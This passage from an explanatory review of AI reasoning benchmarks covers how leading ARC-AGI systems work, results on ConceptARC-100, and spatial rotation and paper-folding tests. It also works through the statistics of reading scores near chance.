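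Chen's 91.25 percent and GPT-6.2's 95.8 percent come from different hidden tasks and very different amounts of hardware, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Chen's score is easier to compare with the previous year's winning score, which was about 67 points lower, because both entries ran offline on the private test. The foundation plans to launch a successor in early 2027 aimed at inventing new ideas, and is now focusing on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games.

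### How the leading systems work

Strong entries often write a program that turns inputs into outputs instead of producing the answer grid directly. They run the program on the example pairs and revise it if the result is wrong. Because the examples come with known outputs, a system can check its hypothesis before it gives an answer.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system of this type. Several agents, each a copy of a language model with its own workspace, write and test programs independently. A "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed outputs. The system used a compressed version of an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and ran for twelve hours on four graphics cards without internet access. It scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the private ranking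 that decides the prizes. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training.

Moghe and Chin give a more detailed account of a simpler system, which they built around DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode switched off. It works as follows:

1. Five copies of the model study the example pairs separately and describe the patterns they find in words.
2. Another copy reads the five descriptions and writes a Python function for the rule.
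3. The system runs the function on the example inputs and compares the results with the known outputs.
4. If a result is wrong, the model gets the input, the expected output and its own output, and revises the function.
5. After five attempts at writing a function, the system submits the two best answers, ranked by how well their functions fit the examples.

On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the model alone solved 15.5 percent in a single reply. Asking it to reason in a structured way raised this to 30 percent, and the five-step system reached 57.5 percent. An extended version, which can also start new explorers when a function keeps failing, reached 67.25 percent at 62 cents per task.

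The gains came mainly from having more ideas to test. Switching off the revision in step 4 lowered the five-step system's score by only 0.75 points, while the option to explore again raised it by 9.75. Moghe and Chin found that choosing by fit to the examples achieved about 95 percent of what a perfect choice among the candidates would have, so better checking could add little unless more of the candidate sets included the right idea.

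The check is also weak because a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the test input, as *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) points out. In the puzzle with the green rings, suppose every closed ring in the examples is square and every open one is round. A program that fills square rings would pass the check, then fail on a closed round ring in the test input. The examples don't rule out the wrong rule, so the solver needs some sense of which rules are more likely.

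A model can also score on these puzzles without writing programs. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, above the winning private score of 2025. Because quite different kinds of system produce ARC scores, the same score need not reflect the same ability.

### Most ARC scores are not scores for seeing

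People see an ARC task as coloured squares. Models usually get it as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. If 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow, the smallest closed ring and its output look like this:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 |
| 3 0 3 | 3 4 3 |
| 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 |

A model that reads the numbers has exact information about every cell, so it doesn't have to recognize colours, find the edges of cells or count them in an image. But cells that touch vertically are far apart in the text. In a grid 30 cells wide, the cell directly below another comes 30 numbers later. The model has to work out the two-dimensional arrangement from the row breaks, which people looking at the picture don't have to do.

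Some researchers do supply images. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a set-up for ARC-AGI-1 in which the model receives the examples and test inputs as a picture instead of the testing software's original text-only version. But the model can still write Python programs to read the numbers that encode the puzzles from its files, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the picture.

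The 95.8 percent score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore strong evidence about how well a model finds rules in grids, but weak evidence about its vision. It can't replace a score on MaRs-VQA or a Bongard test, where a model has to extract the shapes from an image before looking for a rule.

### Does a correct grid mean that the model has found the rule?

An ARC task normally has one or a few test inputs, so a model could get the answer right with a rule that is only partly correct. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested for this by adding five more checks of the same rule: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On the training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the right output grid on 89.1 percent of tasks but passed all five checks on only 58.2 percent. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the figures were 87.6 and 37.6 percent. Both models ran at low reasoning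 effort.

Part of this drop is expected because a model has to pass all five checks on the same task. Claude's pass rates on the individual checks ranged from 66.8 to 91.0 percent. If its failures on different checks had been independent, it would have passed all five on 30.2 percent of tasks, which isn't far below the actual figure, so many of its failures could be separate slips. Gemini passed all five on 58.2 percent of tasks, well above the 40.0 percent expected if its failures were independent. Its failures were therefore concentrated in fewer tasks, as we would expect if it understood some rules thoroughly and others poorly.

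In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models many test inputs for each rule. They started from ConceptARC (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023), which has 160 ARC-style tasks, ten for each of 16 concepts such as "Inside and Outside" or "Count". Each task has three test inputs. Tasks with the same concept have different rules. For example, the rule might be to recolour the lines inside a container in one task, and to remove the coloured cells between two lines in another.

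To make the new set, ConceptARC-100, Mondorf and colleagues wrote a generator that builds each task from three parts. A layout determines what is in the grid, a selector picks out some of the objects, and an action changes them. For example, a task about inside and outside can combine a layout of a yellow frame and scattered red cells, the selector "objects inside the frame" and the action "turn green". Changing the selector to "objects above" a reference object makes it a task about above and below.

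The generator produced 1,600 tasks, 100 per concept, each with three examples and ten test inputs. Reviewers found faults in 6.2 percent of the tasks, and the team corrected them. In a second review, an annotator judged 1,596 of the 1,600 valid. An annotator who didn't know the intended concepts chose the right one from the list of 16 for 96.75 percent of tasks. These checks support the quality of the tasks, but an annotator's judgement that a rule can be inferred doesn't measure how well people would score on the test.

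Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. All of them received the grids as text and reasoned before answering. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right. The percentages are averages over three runs.

| Model | ConceptARC | ConceptARC-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.67 | 63.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.03 | 58.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.86 | 45.41 |
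| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.56 | 32.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.01 | 28.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.56 | 10.50 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 22.57 | 7.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.89 | 4.04 |

The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but all of them did much worse on the new one. Mondorf and colleagues consider the new tasks no harder than the old ones, and possibly easier. They suspect that some models were trained on the original tasks, which have been public since 2023.

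The scores for individual concepts suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. These are the results of Qwen3.5-27B, the best model, on six of them:

| Concept | ConceptARC | ConceptARC-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 97.78 | 83.27 |
| Complete Shape | 78.89 | 77.03 |
| Above and Below | 93.33 | 73.40 |
| Order | 73.33 | 40.27 |
| Same / Different | 95.56 | 36.27 |
| Count | 91.11 | 33.30 |

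If the model had simply memorized the original tasks, its score should have dropped for every concept, but it barely changed for "Complete Shape" and fell by almost 60 points for "Same / Different" and "Count". Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the "Count" score fell because the original tasks usually show the count as a separate bar, whereas the new ones draw it as coloured stripes over the input grid. If they are right, "Count" measures how well a model handles a particular way of drawing the answer as well as whether it can count. Counting looks like one of the model's strengths on the original tasks but its greatest weakness on the new ones.

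The ten test inputs per task show how consistent the models are. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten on 93.21 percent of tasks, but all ten on only 23.17 percent. On about 70 percent of tasks, it got some right and some wrong.

The model solved all ten inputs on 23 percent of tasks, which is between the results expected under two simple assumptions. If the model either had a rule completely or didn't have it at all, it would solve all ten inputs on about 63 percent of tasks, the same as its average score, and none of the inputs on the rest. If every input were an independent trial with a 63.48 percent chance of success, it would solve all ten on about 1 percent of tasks (0.6348¹⁰). The model therefore does much better on some tasks than on others, but a right answer on one input by no means guarantees a right answer on the next.

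Mondorf and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to apply an inferred rule consistently. But the model answered each test input in a separate response and had to infer the rule from the examples again each time, so it may have inferred different rules and applied each one correctly. They also counted a response as wrong if it ran out of space before giving an answer. Asking for all ten outputs in one response, along with the rule in words, would help to separate these causes.

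Faulty items are a less likely cause. For 68.88 percent of the tasks, each of the ten inputs had a correct answer from at least one model, a far larger share than the best model solved consistently. The result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, because all eight models tested were open-weight and some were considerably older.

The number of examples matters too. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC, a small network with 18 million parameters, on only the three examples from each of the 1,600 tasks. It solved 17.59 percent of the test inputs, and solved all ten inputs on 2 percent of tasks. With 24 examples per task, these figures rose to 77.4 and 58.3 percent, higher than those of any of the language models. The language models had only three examples of each rule, so the comparison isn't equal. The results suggest that three examples often left VARC with a partial rule that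 worked for only some inputs.

Finally, to study how models represent the tasks internally, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the numbers inside Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the third example. They measured how often the numbers for one task were closer to those for a task with the same label than to those for a task with a different label. A result of 50 percent would mean no grouping. In one of the middle layers, the figure was 73.4 percent when the label was the action, such as recolouring or moving, and 64.5 percent when it was the concept. Visual similarity explained little of the grouping by action, which was still 71.6 percent when they compared only tasks with similar-looking grids. The model's internal representations therefore seem to reflect the action more than the benchmark's concept labels, even across tasks that look quite different. Mondorf and colleagues note that this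 is a correlation, and that they haven't established whether the model relies on these groupings when it answers.

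## How well do models rotate, fold and assemble shapes?

Models of 2024 and 2025 were much worse than people at rotating, folding and assembling shapes. On most of the tests below, people got 70 to 100 percent of the items right, while the best model usually got fewer than half. Only the scores on one benchmark, Spatial-IQ, include models released in 2026, so the others may not hold for current models. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored 80 percent on VisFactor's standard paper folding items, which is a reason to expect higher scores today.

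### Rotation

SPACE, a benchmark by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, includes an adaptation of the Vandenberg and Kuse mental rotation test in which the three wrong options are rotated copies of a different object. People chose correctly 78.5 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-4o (2024), scored 33.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A simpler text version represents flat figures as grids of characters and allows only a few rotations. GPT-4o scored 41.9 percent on this version, and people scored 90 percent.

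Stogiannidis, McDonagh and Tsaftaris (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used two sets of 200 rotation items. The hard set has plain white objects and four options, two of which are mirror images. The easy set adds colours and a background grid, and drops one of the mirror images. The best model scored a few points above chance on each set. That could easily be luck, because if all 15 models in the results table had guessed on the hard set, the best would typically have scored about 30 percent. The table has no human scores.

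The correct option in these items is the original object turned by 0, 60, 90 or 120 degrees, and at 0 degrees the two pictures are identical. If the four angles were equally common, a model that could only match identical pictures, and guessed on the rest, would score about 44 percent on the hard set. No model scored close to that, so the models probably had trouble even comparing the pictures.

Stogiannidis and colleagues also wrote 80 questions about AI-generated pictures of familiar things. In one, the model must say which way a rabbit would face if it turned in the opposite direction. Some models did much better on these questions than on the cube objects. But a model that recognizes which way the rabbit is facing can answer from the meaning of "opposite", so these scores are weak evidence of mental rotation.

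*SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tests flat rotation and rotation in depth separately. It has 1,180 items in 12 tasks, and a program generated the items for 11 of them. Over the whole benchmark, people averaged 82.5 percent, and the best of the 27 models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), averaged 44.7 percent. OpenAI's o1 (2024) scored 62.5 percent on flat rotation but 28.8 percent on rotation in depth, about the same as guessing. People's scores fell much less, from 90 to 79 percent.

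The rotation in PureSpace is fairly small, at 45 degrees around a vertical axis. People still far outscored the models that Li and colleagues tested.

| Rotation items | Guessing | People | Best model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, images | 25% | 78.5% | GPT-4o (2024) | 33.3% |
| Mind the Gap, easy | 33.3% | not listed | MiniCPM-V-2.6 (2024) | 36.0% |
| Mind the Gap, hard | 25% | not listed | Idefics3 (2024) | 29.5% |
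| SpatialViz-Bench, flat | 23.8% | 90.0% | o1 (2024) | 62.5% |
| SpatialViz-Bench, in depth | 27.5% | 79.2% | Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 40.0% |
| PureSpace, easy | 25% | 96.9% | GPT-5 (2025) | 40.3% |
| PureSpace, hard | 25% | 90.6% | GPT-4o (2024) | 33.9% |

The guessing figures for SpatialViz-Bench come from a run of random answers, so they differ slightly from the exact chance level.

### Rotation items that people get wrong

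*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its pictures show stacks of identical objects, such as boxes or soup cans. In the mental rotation task, the solver sees a stack from two directions, 90 or 180 degrees apart, and must count the objects visible in the second view but not in the first. People answered only 46.4 percent of the 90-degree items and 45.8 percent of the 180-degree items correctly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 40.1 and 36.4 percent.

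Rim and colleagues concluded that the low human scores on mental rotation limit how well the task can distinguish between models. They therefore treated it as a secondary test and focused on counting all the objects in a stack, where people scored 82.1 percent.

Their multiple-choice version suggests that the problem is the answer format. Each of five pictures highlights a different set of objects, and the solver picks the right set. People scored 96.5 percent at 90 degrees and 97.1 percent at 180. They can evidently tell which objects go out of view, even though they often report the wrong number. Small errors would be enough to make the count wrong. If a stack has eleven objects and a person judges each one correctly 93 percent of the time, all eleven will be right only about 45 percent of the time. The options also make the task easier, since checking a highlighted set takes less effort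 than finding every object unaided.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 41.7 and 40.2 percent in the multiple-choice version, where chance is 20 percent. On the 90-degree items, the gap between people and the best model is 55 points in this version and 6 in the other. Some of the larger gap may come from a mistake in the prompt, which described the options as colouring the second view when they coloured the first.

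The free-response scores may also partly reflect guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that counted only 2.1 percent of the stacks correctly, got 25.7 percent of the 90-degree rotation items right. It probably benefited from some numbers being much more common answers than others. If so, much of Claude's 40 percent could also come from plausible guesses.

The task also differs from the rotation tests that psychologists use. The solver sees both views, so it does not have to imagine the stack from the other side. The hard part is matching the objects in one picture to those in the other.

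### Folding paper

Each paper folding item in Mind the Gap has one or two folds, one to three holes and three answer options. One wrong option is missing a hole, and the other is a mirror image of the right answer. Someone who worked out only the number of holes could rule out the first and guess between the other two, scoring 50 percent on average. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025), scored 46 percent, and o1 scored 36.5 percent, close to the chance level of 33.3 percent.

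The paper folding task in SpatialViz-Bench has more folds and holes at its higher levels. People scored 93.8 percent, their best result on any of the 12 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.3 percent, and no other model scored above 35 percent.

The open-ended answers in MentalBlackboard reveal more about what goes wrong. Yilmaz and colleagues published it in February 2026 with results for models up to GPT-5.1 (2025). In the prediction task, the sheet is folded up to four times, and in some items the folded sheet is also rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The model receives these actions as a video, a series of images or text, and has to give the unfolding steps and the final holes.

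In every format, the prompt describes the punched holes in words. Yilmaz and colleagues added these descriptions after models in early tests often misread where a hole was or which way it pointed. The scores therefore reflect a task that is easier to read than the original human test.

OpenAI's o3 (2025) had the best score in all three formats:

| Format | All unfolding steps right | All holes right | All holes right, ignoring direction |
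|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 24.3% | 8.0% | 15.9% |
| Images | 21.0% | 10.5% | 19.1% |
| Text | 25.4% | 25.1% | 25.1% |

With video, o3 gave the right steps for unfolding the sheet three times as often as it gave the right holes. So in at least two thirds of the cases where its steps were right, its holes were wrong. Yilmaz and colleagues conclude that models fail to apply the symmetry even when they give the right steps.

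The last column shows that this conclusion needs some qualification. A hole can be a triangle or a star, for example, and its "direction" is the way the shape points, which a reflection can change. The text version leaves direction out. When Yilmaz and colleagues rescored the other formats without it, o3's score for images nearly caught up with its score for the unfolding steps. (The rescored video figure covers only the 315 items that also exist as text, out of 900.)

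The results for single folds fit this explanation. When the fold was vertical, o3 gave the right unfolding step and the right position, shape and size for every hole, but its full answer was correct only 56 percent of the time. The errors must all have been in direction. An ellipse looks the same at 0 and 180 degrees, so a strict comparison with the answer key could count a correct picture as wrong.

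Diagonal folds caused more serious errors. With a single diagonal fold, o3 gave the right unfolding step only 6 percent of the time and got about half of the hole positions right. A solver that repeated the punched holes from the question and misplaced every reflection would also get half.

Diagonal folds also leave the sheet with an uneven number of layers. Take the 4 by 4 sheet from the worked example in the section on building benchmarks:

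1. Fold the top right corner onto the bottom left corner. The sheet is now a triangle with two layers.
2. Fold the left half of the triangle over to the right, along the line x = 2.
3. Punch a hole at (3, 1.5). Only the flap from step 2 has paper there, so the punch goes through two layers.
4. Unfold the sheet. It has holes at (1, 1.5) and (2.5, 3).

A solver who doubles the number of holes at every fold would also report holes at (3, 1.5) and (2.5, 1), where the paper is intact. Items with uneven layers on which the model reported too many holes made up 12.8 percent of all video answers for o3 and 16.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 (2025). Claude also tended to unfold the sheet more times than it had been folded, which produced extra holes in another 19.1 percent of its video answers.

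The format affected Claude's score more than o3's. When the scoring ignored direction, Claude scored 17.5 percent with text, 4.4 percent with images and 2.9 percent with video. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, scored only 3.2 percent with text, so newer models did not always score better.

### Planning the folds

In MentalBlackboard's planning task, the solver works back from the open sheet to the folds and punches, using a given number of folds and at most two punches. Several plans can produce the same pattern, so a program carries out the model's plan and compares the resulting sheet with the target. This is fairer than comparing the plan with a single reference answer.

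Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, at 10 percent, and o3 scored 9.5 percent. Their plans usually produced too few holes. Some plans used fewer folds than the question required, while others included physically impossible folds or punched the paper where the top layer had nothing beneath it.

People scored 75 percent on planning and on each format of the prediction task. These figures come from only 16 answers per task, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. The items people answered had no more than two steps. On items of the same length, o3 scored 40.6 percent on prediction with text, 21.7 percent with images and 16.7 percent with video, and 14.5 percent on planning. People were probably better on all four, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

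### Transferring a result without folding

Yilmaz and colleagues added a task that requires little or no folding. The solver first sees a complete example, with the folds, the punch and the unfolded sheet. A second example has the same folds, but one property of the hole (size, shape, position or direction) is different. The solver has to work out the new unfolded sheet from the first one.

On this task, o3 scored 71.6 percent, compared with 25 percent on text-based prediction. Yilmaz and colleagues take this as evidence that models can transfer spatial information but struggle to transform it. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since the transfer items use images and have at most two steps. On image-based prediction with the same combinations of steps, which is a closer comparison, o3 scored 21.7 percent, so the gap is slightly wider.

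The transfer task is also easier for reasons unrelated to folding. If the only change is from a circle to a star, the solver can copy the first answer and replace the circles with stars. Models did better on changes of shape and size than on changes of position and direction, which require some spatial reasoning. The 71.6 percent average therefore combines items that need almost no spatial reasoning with items that need a moderate amount.

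### Cube nets and solids

SpatialViz-Bench has two tasks with cube nets. In Cube Unfolding, the solver sees a cube with patterned faces and chooses the net that folds into it. People scored 75 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for the best model, o1, and 20 percent for random guessing. In Cube Reconstruction, the solver starts from the net and either chooses the matching cube or finds the face opposite a given one. People scored 72.9 percent, compared with 40.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and 25.8 percent for random guessing.

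Two squares of a net that lie in a straight row with one square between them always end up on opposite faces of the cube. A solver who knows this can answer some of the opposite-face questions without folding anything, so the combined score for Cube Reconstruction is hard to interpret as a measure of folding.

Other tasks require the solver to picture a solid from a new direction. In SpatialViz-Bench, the solver is given some views of an object and chooses its view from the left. People scored 87.5 percent, o1 scored 49 percent, and random answers scored 31 percent. On the hard items in PureSpace's task with views from above, people scored 99.4 percent. GPT-4o scored 57 percent, the highest score of any model in PureSpace, though similarities among the options may have inflated it.

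### Putting parts together

SPACE includes a version of the Minnesota Paper Form Board, a human test from the first half of the twentieth century. A program cuts a square into five pieces and rotates each one at random. The solver chooses the picture that shows how the pieces fit together without gaps to form the square. The wrong options show squares cut up in other ways.

People scored 84 percent on this test. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), scored 35.5 percent, but with a reported spread of 7 points. Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider all the models near chance. In the simpler text version, GPT-4o scored 50.5 percent and people scored 92 percent.

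Since every option is a finished square, a solver can eliminate any option containing a piece that doesn't match those in the question. This takes careful comparison of shapes but no assembly, so a high score alone wouldn't show skill at composition.

In SpatialViz-Bench's Cube Assembly task, a program splits a stack of small cubes into two or three parts, and the solver finds the missing part. People scored 82.5 percent. Llama 4 Scout (2025) scored 53.8 percent, which looks like one of the better results for a model. Some of its lead over guessing may not have come from looking at the cubes, because a language model that received only the text of the questions scored 45 percent. The text-only sample was probably small, with nine right answers out of 20, since the text-only scores are consistent with a run on 290 of the benchmark's 1,180 items, including 20 from this task.

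PureSpace has a similar task, completing a cube, on which people scored 94.4 percent for easy items and 92.5 percent for hard ones. Among models, GPT-5 scored highest on the easy items, at 36.4 percent, and the much smaller InternVL3.5-8B (2025) scored highest on the hard ones, at 48.3 percent.

Li and colleagues also trained a small image network on each PureSpace task separately. The network trained on rotation got 96.6 percent of the easy rotation items right and 85 percent of the hard ones, far above any of the general models. It scored between 21 and 34 percent on the other two tasks. A model can therefore score high on one kind of item without any general skill with shapes.

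Li and colleagues write that these networks fell to chance on tasks they hadn't trained on, except that the network trained on views from above scored 70.3 percent on the easy completion items and 67.1 percent on the hard ones. The transfer went only one way, since the network trained on completion scored 26 percent or less on views from above. What the first network learned about outlines apparently helped it find the missing piece, so the two tasks may overlap more than one would expect from their names.

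### What makes an item hard?

More folds usually make paper folding harder for models. Claude Opus 4.1's planning score fell from 23 percent with one fold to 13 with two, 4 with three and 0 with four. o3's scores were less regular, at 9, 20, 6 and 3 percent. On the prediction videos, o3 named the right unfolding steps about 42 percent of the time for up to three folds, so its ability to track the steps didn't decline immediately.

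Turning the folded sheet had a larger effect. If someone folds the left half of a sheet over the right, the crease is on the left, and unfolding moves the flap back to the left. After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the crease is at the bottom and the flap has to move down. With one vertical fold, o3 gave the correct unfolding step every time when the sheet wasn't turned, but only 37.5 percent of the time when it was. For horizontal folds, the figure fell from 90.9 to 28.6 percent. Yilmaz and colleagues don't break down the human results this way, so it isn't clear whether turning the sheet lowers people's accuracy as much.

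Doubling the angle between the two views in Spatial-IQ, from 90 to 180 degrees, made little difference to people's accuracy in the free-response format and lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by 3 or 4 points. Whether the rotation was flat or in depth made a much larger difference for o1, though this effect also varied by model. Llama 4 Maverick scored 40 percent on rotation in depth and 20 percent on flat figures, whereas people do better on flat figures.

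Spatial-IQ's counting task provides the best evidence on how models handle hidden objects and larger numbers of parts. The solver counts every object in a stack, including any hidden ones needed to support those that are visible. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B (2026) had the highest model score, 17.7 percent. People's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent for stacks of four to eight objects to 69.1 percent for stacks of 26 or more, while the models' combined accuracy fell from 31.5 to 1 percent.

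Hidden objects also made counting harder for both people and models. People were right 91.2 percent of the time when nothing was hidden and 67.3 percent when at least four objects were hidden. Larger stacks generally hide more objects, so these figures don't separate the effect of size from that of occlusion. Both people and models did better when a stack nearly filled a rectangular block, where the gaps can be counted and subtracted from the full block.

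The same tasks aren't always hard for people and models. In one SpatialViz-Bench task, the solver works out where arrows end up or which moves they made. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95 percent on this task, compared with 90 percent for people, but only 32.5 percent on three-dimensional rotation. A model can probably write out an arrow's moves one at a time, which is harder to do for a rotating solid.

In PureSpace, many models did better on the items that people found harder. Li and colleagues then changed the task so that the models no longer had to work out the geometry. A trained network extracted the object's shape from the picture, and a drawing program produced the view the question required, so the model only had to find the option most like this drawing. GPT-4o's score on the hard items rose from 44.5 to 87.6 percent, and all 14 models now did better on the easy items than on the hard ones.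 The hard items have options that look alike, which makes them harder only for a solver with a roughly correct picture to compare the options with.

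## What does a score near chance tell us?

Many of the rotation and folding scores above are close to what random guessing would produce. A score near chance may mean that a model can't do the task, but it can also result from a test that is too hard to detect a weak ability, or from replies that never reach a final answer. Mind's Eye is a useful example because Sinha and colleagues draw strong conclusions about models from scores of this kind.

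### The results of Mind's Eye

Sinha and colleagues tested 18 models on eight tasks of 100 items each. These are the percentages for people and for the three models from OpenAI and Google:

| Task | Guessing | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Relation Abstraction | 16.7 | 68.0 | 29.0 | 28.4 | 21.1 |
| Hierarchical Pattern Equivalence | 25.0 | 88.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 22.4 |
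| Dynamic Structural Correspondence | 25.0 | 81.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| Visual Conceptual Slippage | 16.7 | 87.0 | 35.3 | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Symmetric Structures | 25.0 | 78.0 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 22.3 |
| Mental Transformation | 25.0 | 81.0 | 35.6 | 32.7 | 25.1 |
| Paper Folding | 25.0 | 80.1 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
| Mental Composition | 25.0 | 82.0 | 51.8 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| Average | 22.9 | 80.7 | 33.1 | 28.3 | 24.3 |

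The paper's abstract gives the top models' scores as "below 50%", which is true of the averages but makes them sound better than they are, since the highest, Gemini's, was 33 percent. All three models clearly beat guessing on only one task, Mental Composition, in which the solver chooses the solid that a flat net folds into. Sinha and colleagues observed that models tended to succeed on this task when the net looked like a cube's and to fail on less familiar solids.

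### How far from chance is far enough?

Someone who guesses on 100 four-option items gets 25 right on average, but the number varies from one attempt to the next. With n items and a chance level of c, the standard deviation of the score is

√(c(1 − c)/n) = √(0.25 × 0.75/100) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. About 95 percent of guessers' scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, which is 25 ± 8.5, or from 16.5 to 33.5 percent. For the two tasks with six options, the same calculation gives a band from 9.4 to 24.0 percent.

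This calculation approximates the distribution of scores with a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such approximations can give misleading intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Here, the exact binomial distribution has a guesser getting between 17 and 33 items right about 95 percent of the time, which is nearly the same answer.

Six of o3's eight scores are inside the guessing band. GPT-4o is above it on three tasks and Gemini on four. Some of these higher scores may be due to chance, because 18 models and eight tasks make 144 scores, and about seven would fall outside the band even if every model guessed on every item. A score inside the band doesn't prove that a model guessed, since a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would score 33 or less about three times in four.

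Combining tasks gives a more precise test because it narrows the guessing band. Across the 700 items outside Mental Composition, the band for the average is 19.5 to 25.7 percent. Gemini averaged 30.4 percent on these items, GPT-4o 27.3 and o3 21.6, so Gemini and GPT-4o did a little better than guessing, while o3 did not.

Raw percentages are also hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of options. Suppose a solver knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected score is then s = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

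k = (s − c)/(1 − c)

On this scale, guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, uses this correction because its questions differ in their number of options. In Mind's Eye, Gemini scores 35.3 percent on Visual Conceptual Slippage and 35.6 percent on Mental Transformation. The corrected scores are 22 and 14 percent because the first task has six options, more than the second. Over all eight tasks, the corrected averages are 75 percent for people, 13 for Gemini, 7 for GPT-4o and 2 for o3.

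The correction doesn't reduce the role of luck. For a four-option task, it divides by 0.75, which widens the guessing band to 11.3 points on either side of zero. It's also possible for k to mismeasure what a solver knows. Someone who can rule out two of the four options on every item, and guesses between the others, would average a corrected score of 33 percent without knowing any of the answers.

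The chance level is harder to choose for tests without answer options. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. That would suit the free-response items in Spatial-IQ.

### What can 11.2 percent mean?

On Dynamic Structural Correspondence, the solver follows two changing shapes and picks the next frame. Random guessing would get 11 or fewer of the 100 items right less than once in a thousand attempts, so o3's score of 11.2 percent is probably not just bad luck. Corrected for chance, the score is −18 percent. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, keeps negative scores like this in its averages instead of raising them to zero. Raising them would hide performance below chance.

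One possible cause is that many of o3's replies contained no usable answer. The language model that extracts the answers marks such replies with an X, which counts as wrong. If o3 guessed whenever it gave an answer, and a share u of its replies had none, its expected score would be 0.25(1 − u). A score of 11.2 percent would then mean that about 55 percent of the replies had no usable answer.

Losses of that size do happen with models that reason at length before they answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training such models, explains that a limit on reply length can cut the model off while it is still reasoning, so it scores zero before it can answer. In *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how models answer historical questions, GLM-5.1 gave complete answers only about 23 percent of the time under a fixed limit, but about 95 percent when the researchers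 switched off its internal reasoning.

Misread answer letters are a less likely cause of a score near chance, since language models are usually good at extracting answers. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, checked 100 extracted answers and found one clear error and one ambiguous case.

Missing answers would also affect how we read o3's other scores. It got between 22 and 26 percent on four of the other four-option tasks. If more than half of its replies on those tasks also had no answer, it must have been right about half the time when it did answer, which is far better than guessing. So either o3 had many more missing answers on this one task, or some of its near-chance scores understate its ability.

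Alternatively, o3 may have consistently chosen one kind of wrong option. Some of the wrong options in this task show the right movement at the wrong moment. A model that extended each movement slightly too far would often choose these and score below chance, even though it had worked out most of the sequence correctly.

Other tests have produced even lower scores for a different reason. In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), several models scored close to 0 percent on a test where random guessing would give 17 percent. The test is contrastive, which typically means that a solver has to match two similar pictures with two similar descriptions. A model that picks the same description for both pictures always fails, so it scores lower than random guessing would. This can't explain o3's result, because Mind's Eye places the correct options at random.

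A faulty answer key is also unlikely, since people scored 81 percent with the same key and both Gemini and GPT-4o scored about 30 percent. But o3's score is one of nine, out of 108 on four-option tasks, that fall below the guessing band, and guessing would put only about three there. The other eight belong to four small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, which may have had trouble giving a clear choice.

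Sinha and colleagues don't report how many replies the extractor marked with an X, a figure that would help to decide between these explanations. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) does report the share of replies with a valid answer, separately from accuracy. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial exploration, reports how often replies were cut off and leaves a model's result out of the ranking if such problems affected more than 15 percent of its responses.

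### Does flat accuracy show a missing ability?

Sinha and colleagues divided their items into easy, medium and hard. Human accuracy fell as the items got harder, while the models' accuracy stayed roughly flat, between about 20 and 45 percent. They concluded that models "lack foundational visuo-cognitive operations" and are not merely struggling with complexity.

The decline in human accuracy across difficulty levels is weaker evidence than it looks, because human answers determined the levels. Under the paper's formal rule, an item is easy if all five people who saw it got it right, hard if at most one did, and medium otherwise. Human accuracy calculated from those same answers must therefore be 100 percent on easy items, between 40 and 80 percent on medium ones, and at most 20 percent on hard ones.

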